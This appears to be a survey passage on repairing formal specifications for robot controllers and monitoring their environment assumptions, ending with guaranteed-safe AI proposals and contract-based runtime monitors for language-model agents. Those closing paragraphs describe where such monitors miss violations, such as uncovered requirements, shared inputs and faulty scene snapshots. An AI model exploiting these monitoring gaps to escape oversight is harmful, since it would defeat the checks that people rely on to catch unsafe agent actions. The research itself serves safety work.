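In Meng and Kress-Gazit's demonstration with the Stretch robot, a tall block stands in the way of the cup, so the robot first has to move the block to another table. After each of the three violations, the program relaxed the assumption, searched for new skills and synthesized a new controller in these times:

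| Violation | Relaxation | Search for skills | Synthesis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone moved to the place where the robot puts the block | 0.4 s | 16 s | 1.1 s | 17.5 s |
| Cup emptied while the robot was carrying it | 0.4 s | 10.7 s | 1.4 s | 12.5 s |
| Cone moved into the robot's path | 0.5 s | 95 s | 2.6 s | 98.1 s |

After the first violation, the program suggested a skill for putting the block where the stone had been. The robot used the skill and then picked up the cup.

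The robot had to return the emptied cup to the loading table, but it was stuck halfway through a skill, in the middle region of the floor. The program suggested two skills, one for driving to a side region and one for driving from there back to the loading area. Another run of the search found a single skill that went straight back, but that run took 38 seconds. The search is random, so its running time and the quality of its result vary.

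The cone blocked the middle region, which both of the robot's driving skills passed through. The program suggested three new skills that went around it, and the robot used them for the rest of the run.

In all three cases, the search took more than 85% of the time. It also becomes much slower as the number of variables grows.

### Repairs proposed by a language model

INPROVF keeps the relaxation and the realizability test but replaces the random search with a large language model. In the tests by Meng and colleagues, this was o1-preview, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024. The framework works in four steps:

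1. The model describes the variables and the current controller's behaviour in ordinary language.
2. The model receives these descriptions, the task, the existing skills and the violation, and proposes new skills in a fixed format.
3. A program checks the format, adds the skills to the relaxed specification and tests whether it is realizable.
4. If it is not, the program computes a counterstrategy and tells the model which safety rule a proposed skill would break or which goal the robot could not reach. The model then tries again, up to five times.

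Meng and colleagues tested 12 violations, with three runs each, in four settings: the factory from the earlier demonstration, a larger version of it, an apartment where a robot does laundry, and an emergency room patrolled by a swarm of robots. INPROVF succeeded in 35 of 36 runs, or 97%. It succeeded in 56% of runs without the descriptions in ordinary language, and in 72% without the feedback from the counterstrategy.

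In the small factory, INPROVF took 92 seconds on average and the random search took 144 seconds. In the three larger settings, the random search never finished within the limit of 3,000 seconds. When Meng and colleagues removed the limit for one violation, the random search ran for more than five hours before running out of memory.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards INPROVF because the times exclude its first step, which runs once per setting before the robot starts. Meng and colleagues also note that the random search ran unoptimized code on ordinary processors, while the language model ran on highly optimized graphics hardware. But these differences are unlikely to explain cases where the search fails to finish.

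The program rejects any proposal that leaves the specification unrealizable, so the guarantee does not depend on the model's reliability. A better model would succeed more often or in fewer attempts, but the guarantee would be the same. The program checks only the specification, so a skill that the robot could not physically perform would also pass.

### Weakening the guarantees

When no new skill can help, the specification can be weakened instead. Buckworth, Alrajeh and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting specifications for reactive controllers*, present an algorithm that weakens the assumptions to fit the observed violation and then, if necessary, weakens the guarantees. It combines synthesis with symbolic learning, which searches for logical formulas that fit given examples. On a series of benchmarks, the algorithm found realizable specifications in almost all cases.

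The new specification can be realizable and still be poor. Georgescu and colleagues illustrate this with the bus arbiter. Suppose the third party locks it at the first step, violating the assumption □(active).

If the program deletes only the assumption, the third party may keep the arbiter locked forever. The rule against granting while locked then conflicts with the duty to serve the first device and with the duty to serve the second. Deleting the rule resolves both conflicts. Buckworth and colleagues' method deletes the assumption and the rule, so the new arbiter ignores the lock. Anyone who relied on the lock would need to know this.

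If the program instead weakens the assumption to □◇(active), the arbiter waits while locked and serves the devices once it is active again, so every guarantee stays in the specification.

Georgescu and colleagues also mention a third option, □(grant → active), which assumes that the arbiter is active whenever it grants a request. They describe this as another way to keep every guarantee. But this assumption is logically equivalent to the rule that the arbiter makes no grants while locked, so the repair assumes one of the things the arbiter is supposed to guarantee.

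If the third party locks the arbiter forever while a device is waiting, the arbiter can satisfy A → S only by granting the request anyway. Granting it breaks the rule but also makes the assumption false, so the implication is true. The well-separation check would flag this specification, because the arbiter can violate the assumption whenever it is locked.

The options differ most when the lock is permanent:

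| Assumption | Rule against granting while locked | What the arbiter does | What a monitor of the assumption reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| □(active), the original | In the specification | Anything, because the proof no longer applies | A violation at the first locked step |
| None | Deleted | Grants requests | Nothing |
| □(grant → active) | In the specification, but broken | Grants a request | A violation when the arbiter breaks the rule |
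| □◇(active) | In the specification and obeyed | Waits forever | Nothing |

### Searching for the least damaging change

Georgescu and colleagues define an acceptable revision as one that admits the observed behaviour, only weakens the original assumptions and guarantees, and is realizable. Replacing every assumption and guarantee with "true" meets this definition, so they also rank the acceptable revisions. Stronger guarantees are better because they preserve more of the original task. If two revisions have equivalent guarantees, the one with stronger assumptions is better. If each preserves something that the other loses, they cannot be ranked logically, and a person has to choose.

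Their algorithm can weaken a safety formula □(P → Q) in three ways:

- Add a condition to P, so that the formula applies in fewer situations.
- Add an alternative to Q, so that there are more ways to satisfy the formula.
- Replace Q with ◇Q, so that Q may come true later. Without a condition P, this turns □Q into □◇Q.

The algorithm first weakens only the violated assumptions. If the resulting specification is realizable, it leaves the guarantees unchanged. Otherwise, it takes a run from a counterstrategy, weakens the guarantees just enough to allow that run, and repeats. Finally, it conjoins the assumptions from all the solutions it has found. The conjunction admits the observed behaviour because each solution's assumptions do, and strengthening the assumptions cannot make a realizable specification unrealizable.

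Georgescu and colleagues compared this algorithm with a baseline that only deletes formulas on five case studies. These were the arbiter, a lift, a mine pump and two versions of a traffic system. By their ranking, the algorithm's result was better in all five. For the arbiter and one traffic system, the algorithm kept every guarantee, while deletion lost some. For the lift and the other traffic system, both methods kept every guarantee, but the algorithm kept stronger assumptions.

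The mine pump must run when the water is high and must stay off when there is methane, because running it could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together, but they are observed together. The baseline deletes one guarantee or the other, giving a pump that is always on or always off. A more careful revision keeps the methane rule and requires the pump to run when the water is high *and* there is no methane.

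Georgescu and colleagues report that their algorithm preserved all the original guarantees in the five studies. Even so, the mine pump controller cannot obey both rules in the situation that prompted the revision, because the pump would have to be on and off at once. A specification that contains both rules unchanged is therefore realizable only if its assumptions fail in that situation.

The algorithm is slow because it is thorough. For the mine pump, it examined 4,571 specifications, of which 3,762 were realizable, before reducing them to one. Georgescu and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet suitable for use while a system is running. They suggest computing revisions in advance for violations that designers expect, but this does not help with unexpected ones.

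A faster alternative is to accept a single repair without searching for the best one. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, run Buckworth and colleagues' method during execution. Their system trains an agent by reward while a "shield", a program computed from a GR(1) specification, overrides any of the agent's actions that would break it. When an assumption fails, the system repairs the specification and computes a new shield. In tests on the mine pump and the Atari game Seaquest, agents with this shield complied perfectly with the logical rules and earned close to the best possible reward.

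### How much one violation reveals

A single violation proves that an assumption is false but gives little information about what else the environment may do. An obstacle that enters an aisle once might return every hour or never again. A program that relaxes the assumption therefore has to guess what else to allow, and may allow too little or too much.

Meng and Kress-Gazit's method relaxes the assumption as little as possible. If the cone moved in the same way while the block stood on a different table, the monitor would report a new violation. The robot would have to stop again, and its program would have to relax the assumption again and perhaps search for more skills. This is tedious, but the revised assumption never goes beyond what the robot has seen the cone do.

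Georgescu and colleagues argue for weakening an assumption cautiously, against the usual preference for the weakest sufficient assumption. After a single violation, a much weaker assumption may allow behaviour that nobody has observed, which they call overgeneralisation. This may later force the program to give up a guarantee unnecessarily.

Take the one-route game, and suppose the robot must complete each round trip between Loading and Assembly within 60 steps. An undisturbed trip takes four. The original assumption is □(Aisle clear), and the obstacle violates it by entering the Aisle once, for one step. Three possible revisions are:

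| Revised assumption | Longest possible trip |
|---|---|
| *Brief*: the obstacle may enter any number of times, for one step each time | 6 steps |
| *Rare*: the obstacle enters at most once, for up to 50 steps | 54 steps |
| *Both*: the obstacle enters at most once, for one step | 5 steps |

Suppose the program chooses *Rare*, and the obstacle then enters a second time for one step. If the program then allows two entries of up to 50 steps each, both could happen during the same trip. That trip could take 104 steps, so the robot could no longer guarantee the deadline. If the program had chosen *Both*, the second entry would also have violated that assumption, but the program could have relaxed it to *Brief* and still guaranteed the deadline.

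Georgescu and colleagues also consider two ways to avoid the choice. The program could assume only that *Brief* or *Rare* is true, but such a disjunction does not always fit the GR(1) form. It could also collect more observations before deciding, but a deployed system may not get enough.

Their argument is a good reason to relax assumptions gradually, but it doesn't show that the strongest revision is likely to be true. *Both* is false whenever *Brief* or *Rare* is false, so it will be violated at least as often as either. After each violation, the robot has no guarantee until it has a new controller. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that their preference appears to contradict the usual idea of robustness. They instead call a system robust if it can save as much of its task as possible whatever happens. This definition makes sense only if a revision is quick enough to be worth repeating.

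### Repairs that no monitor can check

Weakening a safety assumption to a liveness assumption can restore the proof, but it can also prevent a monitor from detecting violations. With □(active), a monitor reports the lock on the arbiter immediately. With □◇(active), no finite run can violate the assumption, so if a third party locked the arbiter and left, both devices would wait forever and the monitor would report nothing. The user's assumption about the Aisle in Wong and colleagues' method has the same drawback.

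Meng and Kress-Gazit's method avoids this problem because the relaxed formula □(ψ ∨ r) is still a condition on a single step and adding skills requires no new liveness assumption. The monitor can therefore check the revised specification as easily as the original.

Georgescu and colleagues do not discuss how to monitor a revised assumption, but their ranking favours assumptions that a monitor can check. For example, "the arbiter is never locked for two steps in a row" also admits the observed lock and preserves every guarantee. It implies □◇(active), so it is stronger and ranks higher. The formulas in their search refer to at most one step back and one step ahead, so the search can propose a limit of one or two steps on a lock, but not a limit of 20.

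Putting such a limit in the specification has the same drawback as a deadline for the blocked Aisle. If a lock exceeds the limit, the arbiter no longer has to obey any of its rules, including the one against granting while locked.

The remedy is again to synthesize the controller under □◇(active) and leave the limit to the monitor. A repair program could do this automatically whenever it replaces a safety assumption with a liveness assumption. One observed lock is not enough to choose a good limit, but a bad limit in the monitor causes only a false or late alarm, without invalidating a guarantee.

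## What the written assumptions leave out

A monitor can find that a formula is false, and a repair program can then weaken it, but neither helps if the condition that failed was never in the specification. A search drone that tilts while taking a photograph can satisfy every formula in its specification and still miss the person lying below it. Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues (2022), in *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*, trace such failures to the steps that connect a specification with the physical world.

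### From the world to the formula and back

The user of a warehouse robot wants a claim about the building: if staff leave the obstacle alone, the robot reaches Loading without hitting anything. Call this claim Aʷ → Sʷ, where w stands for the world. It concerns positions, speeds and angles, and current synthesis tools need something simpler. The designer therefore replaces both sides with formulas over a finite set of propositions, and the tool proves A → S. The proof reaches the building only through a chain of three implications:

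Aʷ → A → S → Sʷ

| Link | What it means for the warehouse robot | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Aʷ → A | If staff leave the obstacle alone, the recorded trace has it in the Walkway at every step. | The designer's judgement |
| A → S | If the trace has the obstacle in the Walkway at every step, it also has the robot reaching Loading and never sharing a region with the obstacle. | The proof |
| S → Sʷ | If the trace has the robot in Loading and never in the obstacle's region, the robot has really arrived and hit nothing. | The designer's judgement |

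Gorostiaga and colleagues call Aʷ and the two outer links implicit assumptions, meaning that the mathematical model does not contain them. A designer may still well have written them down somewhere else.

If the first link fails, A is false of the trace even though nothing unusual has happened in the building. This happened with the forklift's flickering station sensor, and a monitor for A would have reported it. If the last link fails, the robot can miss its real goal while A and S are both true of the trace, so a monitor for A would report nothing.

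Gorostiaga and colleagues use the term silent mission failure for a run in which the robot misses Sʷ because Aʷ is false, and the user cannot tell the run from a successful one. Aʷ → Sʷ is still vacuously true of such a run. A written assumption can also fail silently if nobody monitors it, as when the office robot drops its package behind a shut door.

### A search that misses the person

Zudaire, Gorostiaga and colleagues (2021), in *Assumption Monitoring Using Runtime Verification for UAV Temporal Task Plan Executions*, work through the chain for a drone that searches an area for a missing person. Stated directly, the goal is that at some moment the drone's position equals the person's. No drone flies that precisely, so the designers rely on a sensor and a grid of points to visit. Three lengths then matter:

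- The sensor detects the person whenever the drone is within a distance s.
- The drone comes within a distance e of every point it aims for.
- Every place in the area is within a distance d of some grid point.

If d + e ≤ s, a drone that visits every grid point will find anyone who is there. The person is at most d from some grid point, and the drone comes within e of that point, so the two are then at most d + e apart. In the group's real flights, the grid squares were 4 metres wide, and a monitor checked that the drone was within 1 metre of its target. The corner of such a square is 2.8 metres from its centre, so the sensor must reach at least 3.8 metres in every direction.

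None of these lengths appears in the specification, whose goal is:

◇(person reported ∨ every location visited)

The written assumptions are that a drone sent to a location eventually arrives, that it does not arrive anywhere else first, and that the sensor answers a request before the drone leaves the location.

Suppose a gust rolls the drone by 20 degrees while its camera, fixed to the body and pointing straight down, takes a picture from a height of 8.5 metres. The picture is centred 8.5 × tan 20°, or about 3.1 metres, to one side, outside the square. The drone has arrived, and the answer "no person" comes before it leaves. Every written assumption holds, and the goal is met once the drone has visited the other locations. The searchers cross the square off their map, although the picture does not cover all of it.

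### Monitors that measure physical conditions

Roll is an angle, so Gorostiaga and colleagues write their monitors in Lola, a language for computing new streams of values from streams of measurements. A Lola monitor can report whether a limit was exceeded and by how much. Its memory use does not grow with the length of the flight, so an engineer can calculate beforehand how much it needs.

The first mission was a search with a no-fly zone. One monitor calculated how far the drone had entered the zone, if at all. The other checked the conditions for a usable photograph. In Zudaire and colleagues' version, the drone had to be within 1 metre of its target and more than 8 metres up, with roll and pitch below 3 degrees (0.0523 radians). A tilt of 3 degrees shifts the picture by less than half a metre. A camera may take several seconds to capture an image, so these conditions had to hold from the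 command until the response. They are stricter than coverage requires, so an alarm means only that the photograph may have missed some ground.

The group flew this mission with a real drone, a small Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 quadcopter carrying a Raspberry Pi Zero W, a cheap single-board computer. The battery limited the search to 116 locations. The computer logged the flight data, and the monitors checked the log after landing and found assumption violations. Their memory use stayed at about 13.4 megabytes. A check after landing comes too late to correct the flight, but the searchers can learn from it that a negative result is inconclusive and which places to search again.

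In the second mission, which was only simulated, a fixed-wing aircraft patrolled three locations while the wind grew stronger. Its path planner ignored wind and assumed turns of constant radius, which require a constant speed over the ground. A monitor used a simplified model of the aircraft to simulate the rest of the flight in steps of 0.05 seconds and predict how far from the next location the aircraft would pass.

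On the second trip from the first location to the second, the predicted error rose above 100 metres, so the aircraft was going to miss the 50-metre-wide target square completely. The alarm triggered new path calculations until one led to the target. After the second visit to the third location, the wind was too strong and the aircraft received an order to return to its launch point.

In a further simulation by Zudaire and colleagues, the controller received the predictions as inputs. The specification required the aircraft to try again after a near miss, skip a location it could not reach, and abort the mission if it drifted too far. In a strong headwind, the aircraft skipped one location, flew to the next and then aborted the mission. The specification now includes the effect of wind, so the proof must account for it. But the new inputs depend on the simplified flight model, so the model's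 accuracy becomes an implicit assumption. The designers could add these inputs only because they had already thought of wind.

### An event with no proposition

The warehouse robot's model can describe much less than the drone monitors. In Meng and Kress-Gazit's example, each input proposition represents whether one listed object is in one region, so two objects and four regions give eight propositions.

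Suppose a worker leaves a ladder in the Aisle. The ladder is not a listed object, so none of the eight propositions changes. The static-obstacle assumption still holds on the trace, the monitor reports no violation, and the robot drives into the ladder. An "out of model" verdict would not help, because it requires an observation that contradicts the model, and here there is none.

The designer can add a catch-all proposition, such as "there is an unlisted object in the Aisle", which would cover a ladder but not a patch of oil on the floor. Each addition enlarges the synthesis game and gives the environment another way to interfere, which may leave the robot with no winning strategy. D'Ippolito and colleagues observe that no plan can guarantee results in a model where everything can go wrong, so a designer who wants a proof has to leave some possible failures out of the model.

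### A wrong mapping from readings to propositions

A proposition also needs a rule for when it is true. Meng and Kress-Gazit use a grounding function, which maps each proposition to the set of physical states in which it is true. Its inverse turns measured positions into propositions. In their example, an obstacle at (3.8, 0.5) makes "obstacle in Walkway" true.

Assigning an obstacle to a region by its centre treats the obstacle as a point. If a pallet 1.2 metres long lies at right angles to the boundary between the Walkway and the Aisle, with its centre 0.3 metres inside the Walkway, then 0.3 metres of it stick out into the Aisle. A robot in the Aisle can hit that end even though the trace puts the robot and the pallet in different regions.

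The monitor can also report a violation when nobody has touched the pallet. If the pallet's centre lies almost on the boundary, measurement noise can move the measured centre into the Aisle and back, and the robot stops unnecessarily. The designer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, for instance by counting the pallet as "in the Aisle" whenever its centre is within 0.6 metres of the boundary. This prevents the collision but causes more unnecessary stops.

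### Shared sensors

In Meng and Kress-Gazit's algorithm, the controller and the monitor get their inputs from the same inverse grounding function. If a shelf hides the obstacle from the tracking cameras, and the software keeps reporting the obstacle's last known position, a worker could push it into the Aisle without either input changing. The controller would still receive "obstacle in Walkway" and continue with move_1. The monitor would compare the reported positions before and after the step, both "obstacle in Walkway", and find the assumption satisfied even though the obstacle had moved.

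The drone monitors have a similar weakness. They smooth position and tilt measurements before using them, which removes random jitter but not a constant error. If the tilt sensor is mounted at a 10-degree angle, the monitor will accept photographs taken at that tilt.

A separate sensor that feeds only the monitor, such as a pressure mat on the floor of the Aisle, would detect the hidden obstacle. If the cameras and the mat each miss one obstacle in a thousand and fail independently, both will miss the same obstacle only once in a million. Independence is another assumption, and a power cut that disables both devices would violate it.

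### The case for stating assumptions

A controller depends on conditions in its environment whether or not anyone writes them down. If the document omits them, people may discover them only after an accident.

People who know the building can review and dispute a specific condition once it is written down. If the condition is "nobody moves the obstacle during a delivery", a warehouse manager can point out that the night shift moves pallets at ten. That objection is easier to settle than an argument about whether the robot is safe in general.

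A program can monitor a written condition. For example, all three failures that Maoz and Ringert reported from the forklift's runs contradicted safety assumptions in the specification, so a monitor for those assumptions would have identified each cause as soon as it occurred.

Finally, the split between A and S helps assign responsibility. Without a written A, each party can claim afterwards that the other should have known better. If the log records that a worker moved the obstacle before the robot hit it, the warehouse broke its side of the agreement. If the robot hit an obstacle that never moved, the supplier broke its side. Strict semantics fits this use because its verdict depends on which side broke its safety conditions first.

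### The case against

The sceptic's first worry is that readers will take a written list of assumptions to be complete. Someone who has checked all five assumptions on a list is likely to stop, because nothing on the page shows that a sixth is missing. Smith's refrigerator contract had this problem long before synthesis tools. These tools may make it worse, since some assumptions may be listed only because synthesis failed without them.

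The sceptic also argues that the proof only replaces the question of whether the robot is safe with the question of whether the model fits the warehouse. The second question may be just as hard to answer, and fewer people are able to attempt it.

Assumptions can also shift responsibility unfairly. A supplier who writes "no person or object enters the Aisle while the robot is operating" makes its own proof very easy and puts the customer at fault in almost every accident. The manager could dispute this assumption, but only if they read it before signing and have another supplier to go to.

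Neither side thinks that proving A → S shows that A is true, and both prefer monitored assumptions to unmonitored ones. They disagree about how much of the risk lies in conditions nobody wrote down, and whether listing assumptions leads people to look for the missing ones or to stop looking.

The three forklift failures involved written assumptions, while tilt and wind were missing from the drone's discrete specification. But these are a handful of cases that researchers chose to publish. A warehouse could find out which kind of failure is more common there by recording, for every incident, whether the condition that failed was on its list of assumptions. If the condition was listed in eighteen incidents out of twenty, better monitors are the obvious investment, but if it was listed in only three, the money should go into trials and into asking the staff what usually goes wrong.

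### The same dispute over advanced AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees of this kind for advanced AI systems. A world model would describe how a system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification would define the acceptable effects, and a verifier would prove that the system meets the specification in the model, or bound the probability that it does not. The paper responds to the objection that no such model will be accurate enough. It argues that every approach to AI safety rests on beliefs about the world, and "a world model simply makes these assumptions explicit". Regulators and the public could then challenge these assumptions.

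Dalrymple and colleagues also show how a known error rate in the model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, an ε of one in 10,000 gives about 90%, but an ε of one in 1,000 gives only 37%. The value of ε does not come from the proof. They recommend checking at run time for signs that the model is inaccurate and having a trustworthy backup system ready to take over, because simply switching off the controller of a moving car would be unsafe.

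Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols rather than to the physical world. Engineers verified software for the lander of the Mars rover Perseverance, but by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Showing that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of viruses and human bodies, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell. Dickson expects AI to help much more with proofs than with models. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that using a world model doesn't solve the problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit". He would prefer that developers directly analyse what could go wrong.

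Dalrymple and colleagues and Hatfield-Dodds both recommend combining several methods, and they agree most about modest claims. A proof that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials needs a far smaller world model than a proof about DNA.

Agents built on language models offer a way to measure what a written list of assumptions misses, because they act through software tools and a program can read every call. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) give each rule an assumption about the agent's environment, such as valid data from a policy service, and a guarantee about the agent, such as keeping refunds within the limit. Their monitor reports separately whether the assumption failed or the agent broke the guarantee. They say Agent-C, a 2025 system for enforcing temporal rules, does not make this distinction. Because sessions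 end, the monitor can also determine that something required to happen eventually did not. On a benchmark of customer-service procedures, the monitor raised the share of forbidden tasks correctly blocked from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted tasks barely changed.

Xiao and colleagues then replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from the same benchmark, and the contracts caught 75.1% of them. Supplying the correct value of the most influential proposition raised this only to 75.4%. They attribute the remaining quarter to requirements that the contracts did not cover. Missing rules mattered far more than wrong mappings in this test, although the figure covers whole contracts, not just environment assumptions. The monitor also relies on the surrounding software to report events accurately, so it shares that software's errors.

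Two other systems leave similar gaps. *Soteria* (2026) attaches a precondition and a postcondition to each tool. A run conforms if it satisfies the specifications and every call meets its precondition, but a separate test checks whether the task was completed, for example whether a customer's reservation was cancelled. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) checks a robot's safety conditions before and after each action and halts the robot permanently at the first violation. It evaluates the conditions against a snapshot of the scene, so an error in the snapshot can hide a violation.

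*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that a verifier can analyse, and points to methods for measuring how far a learned model departs from its environment. These measurements could provide an estimate of ε as long as the environment stays similar to the one in which the agent learned.
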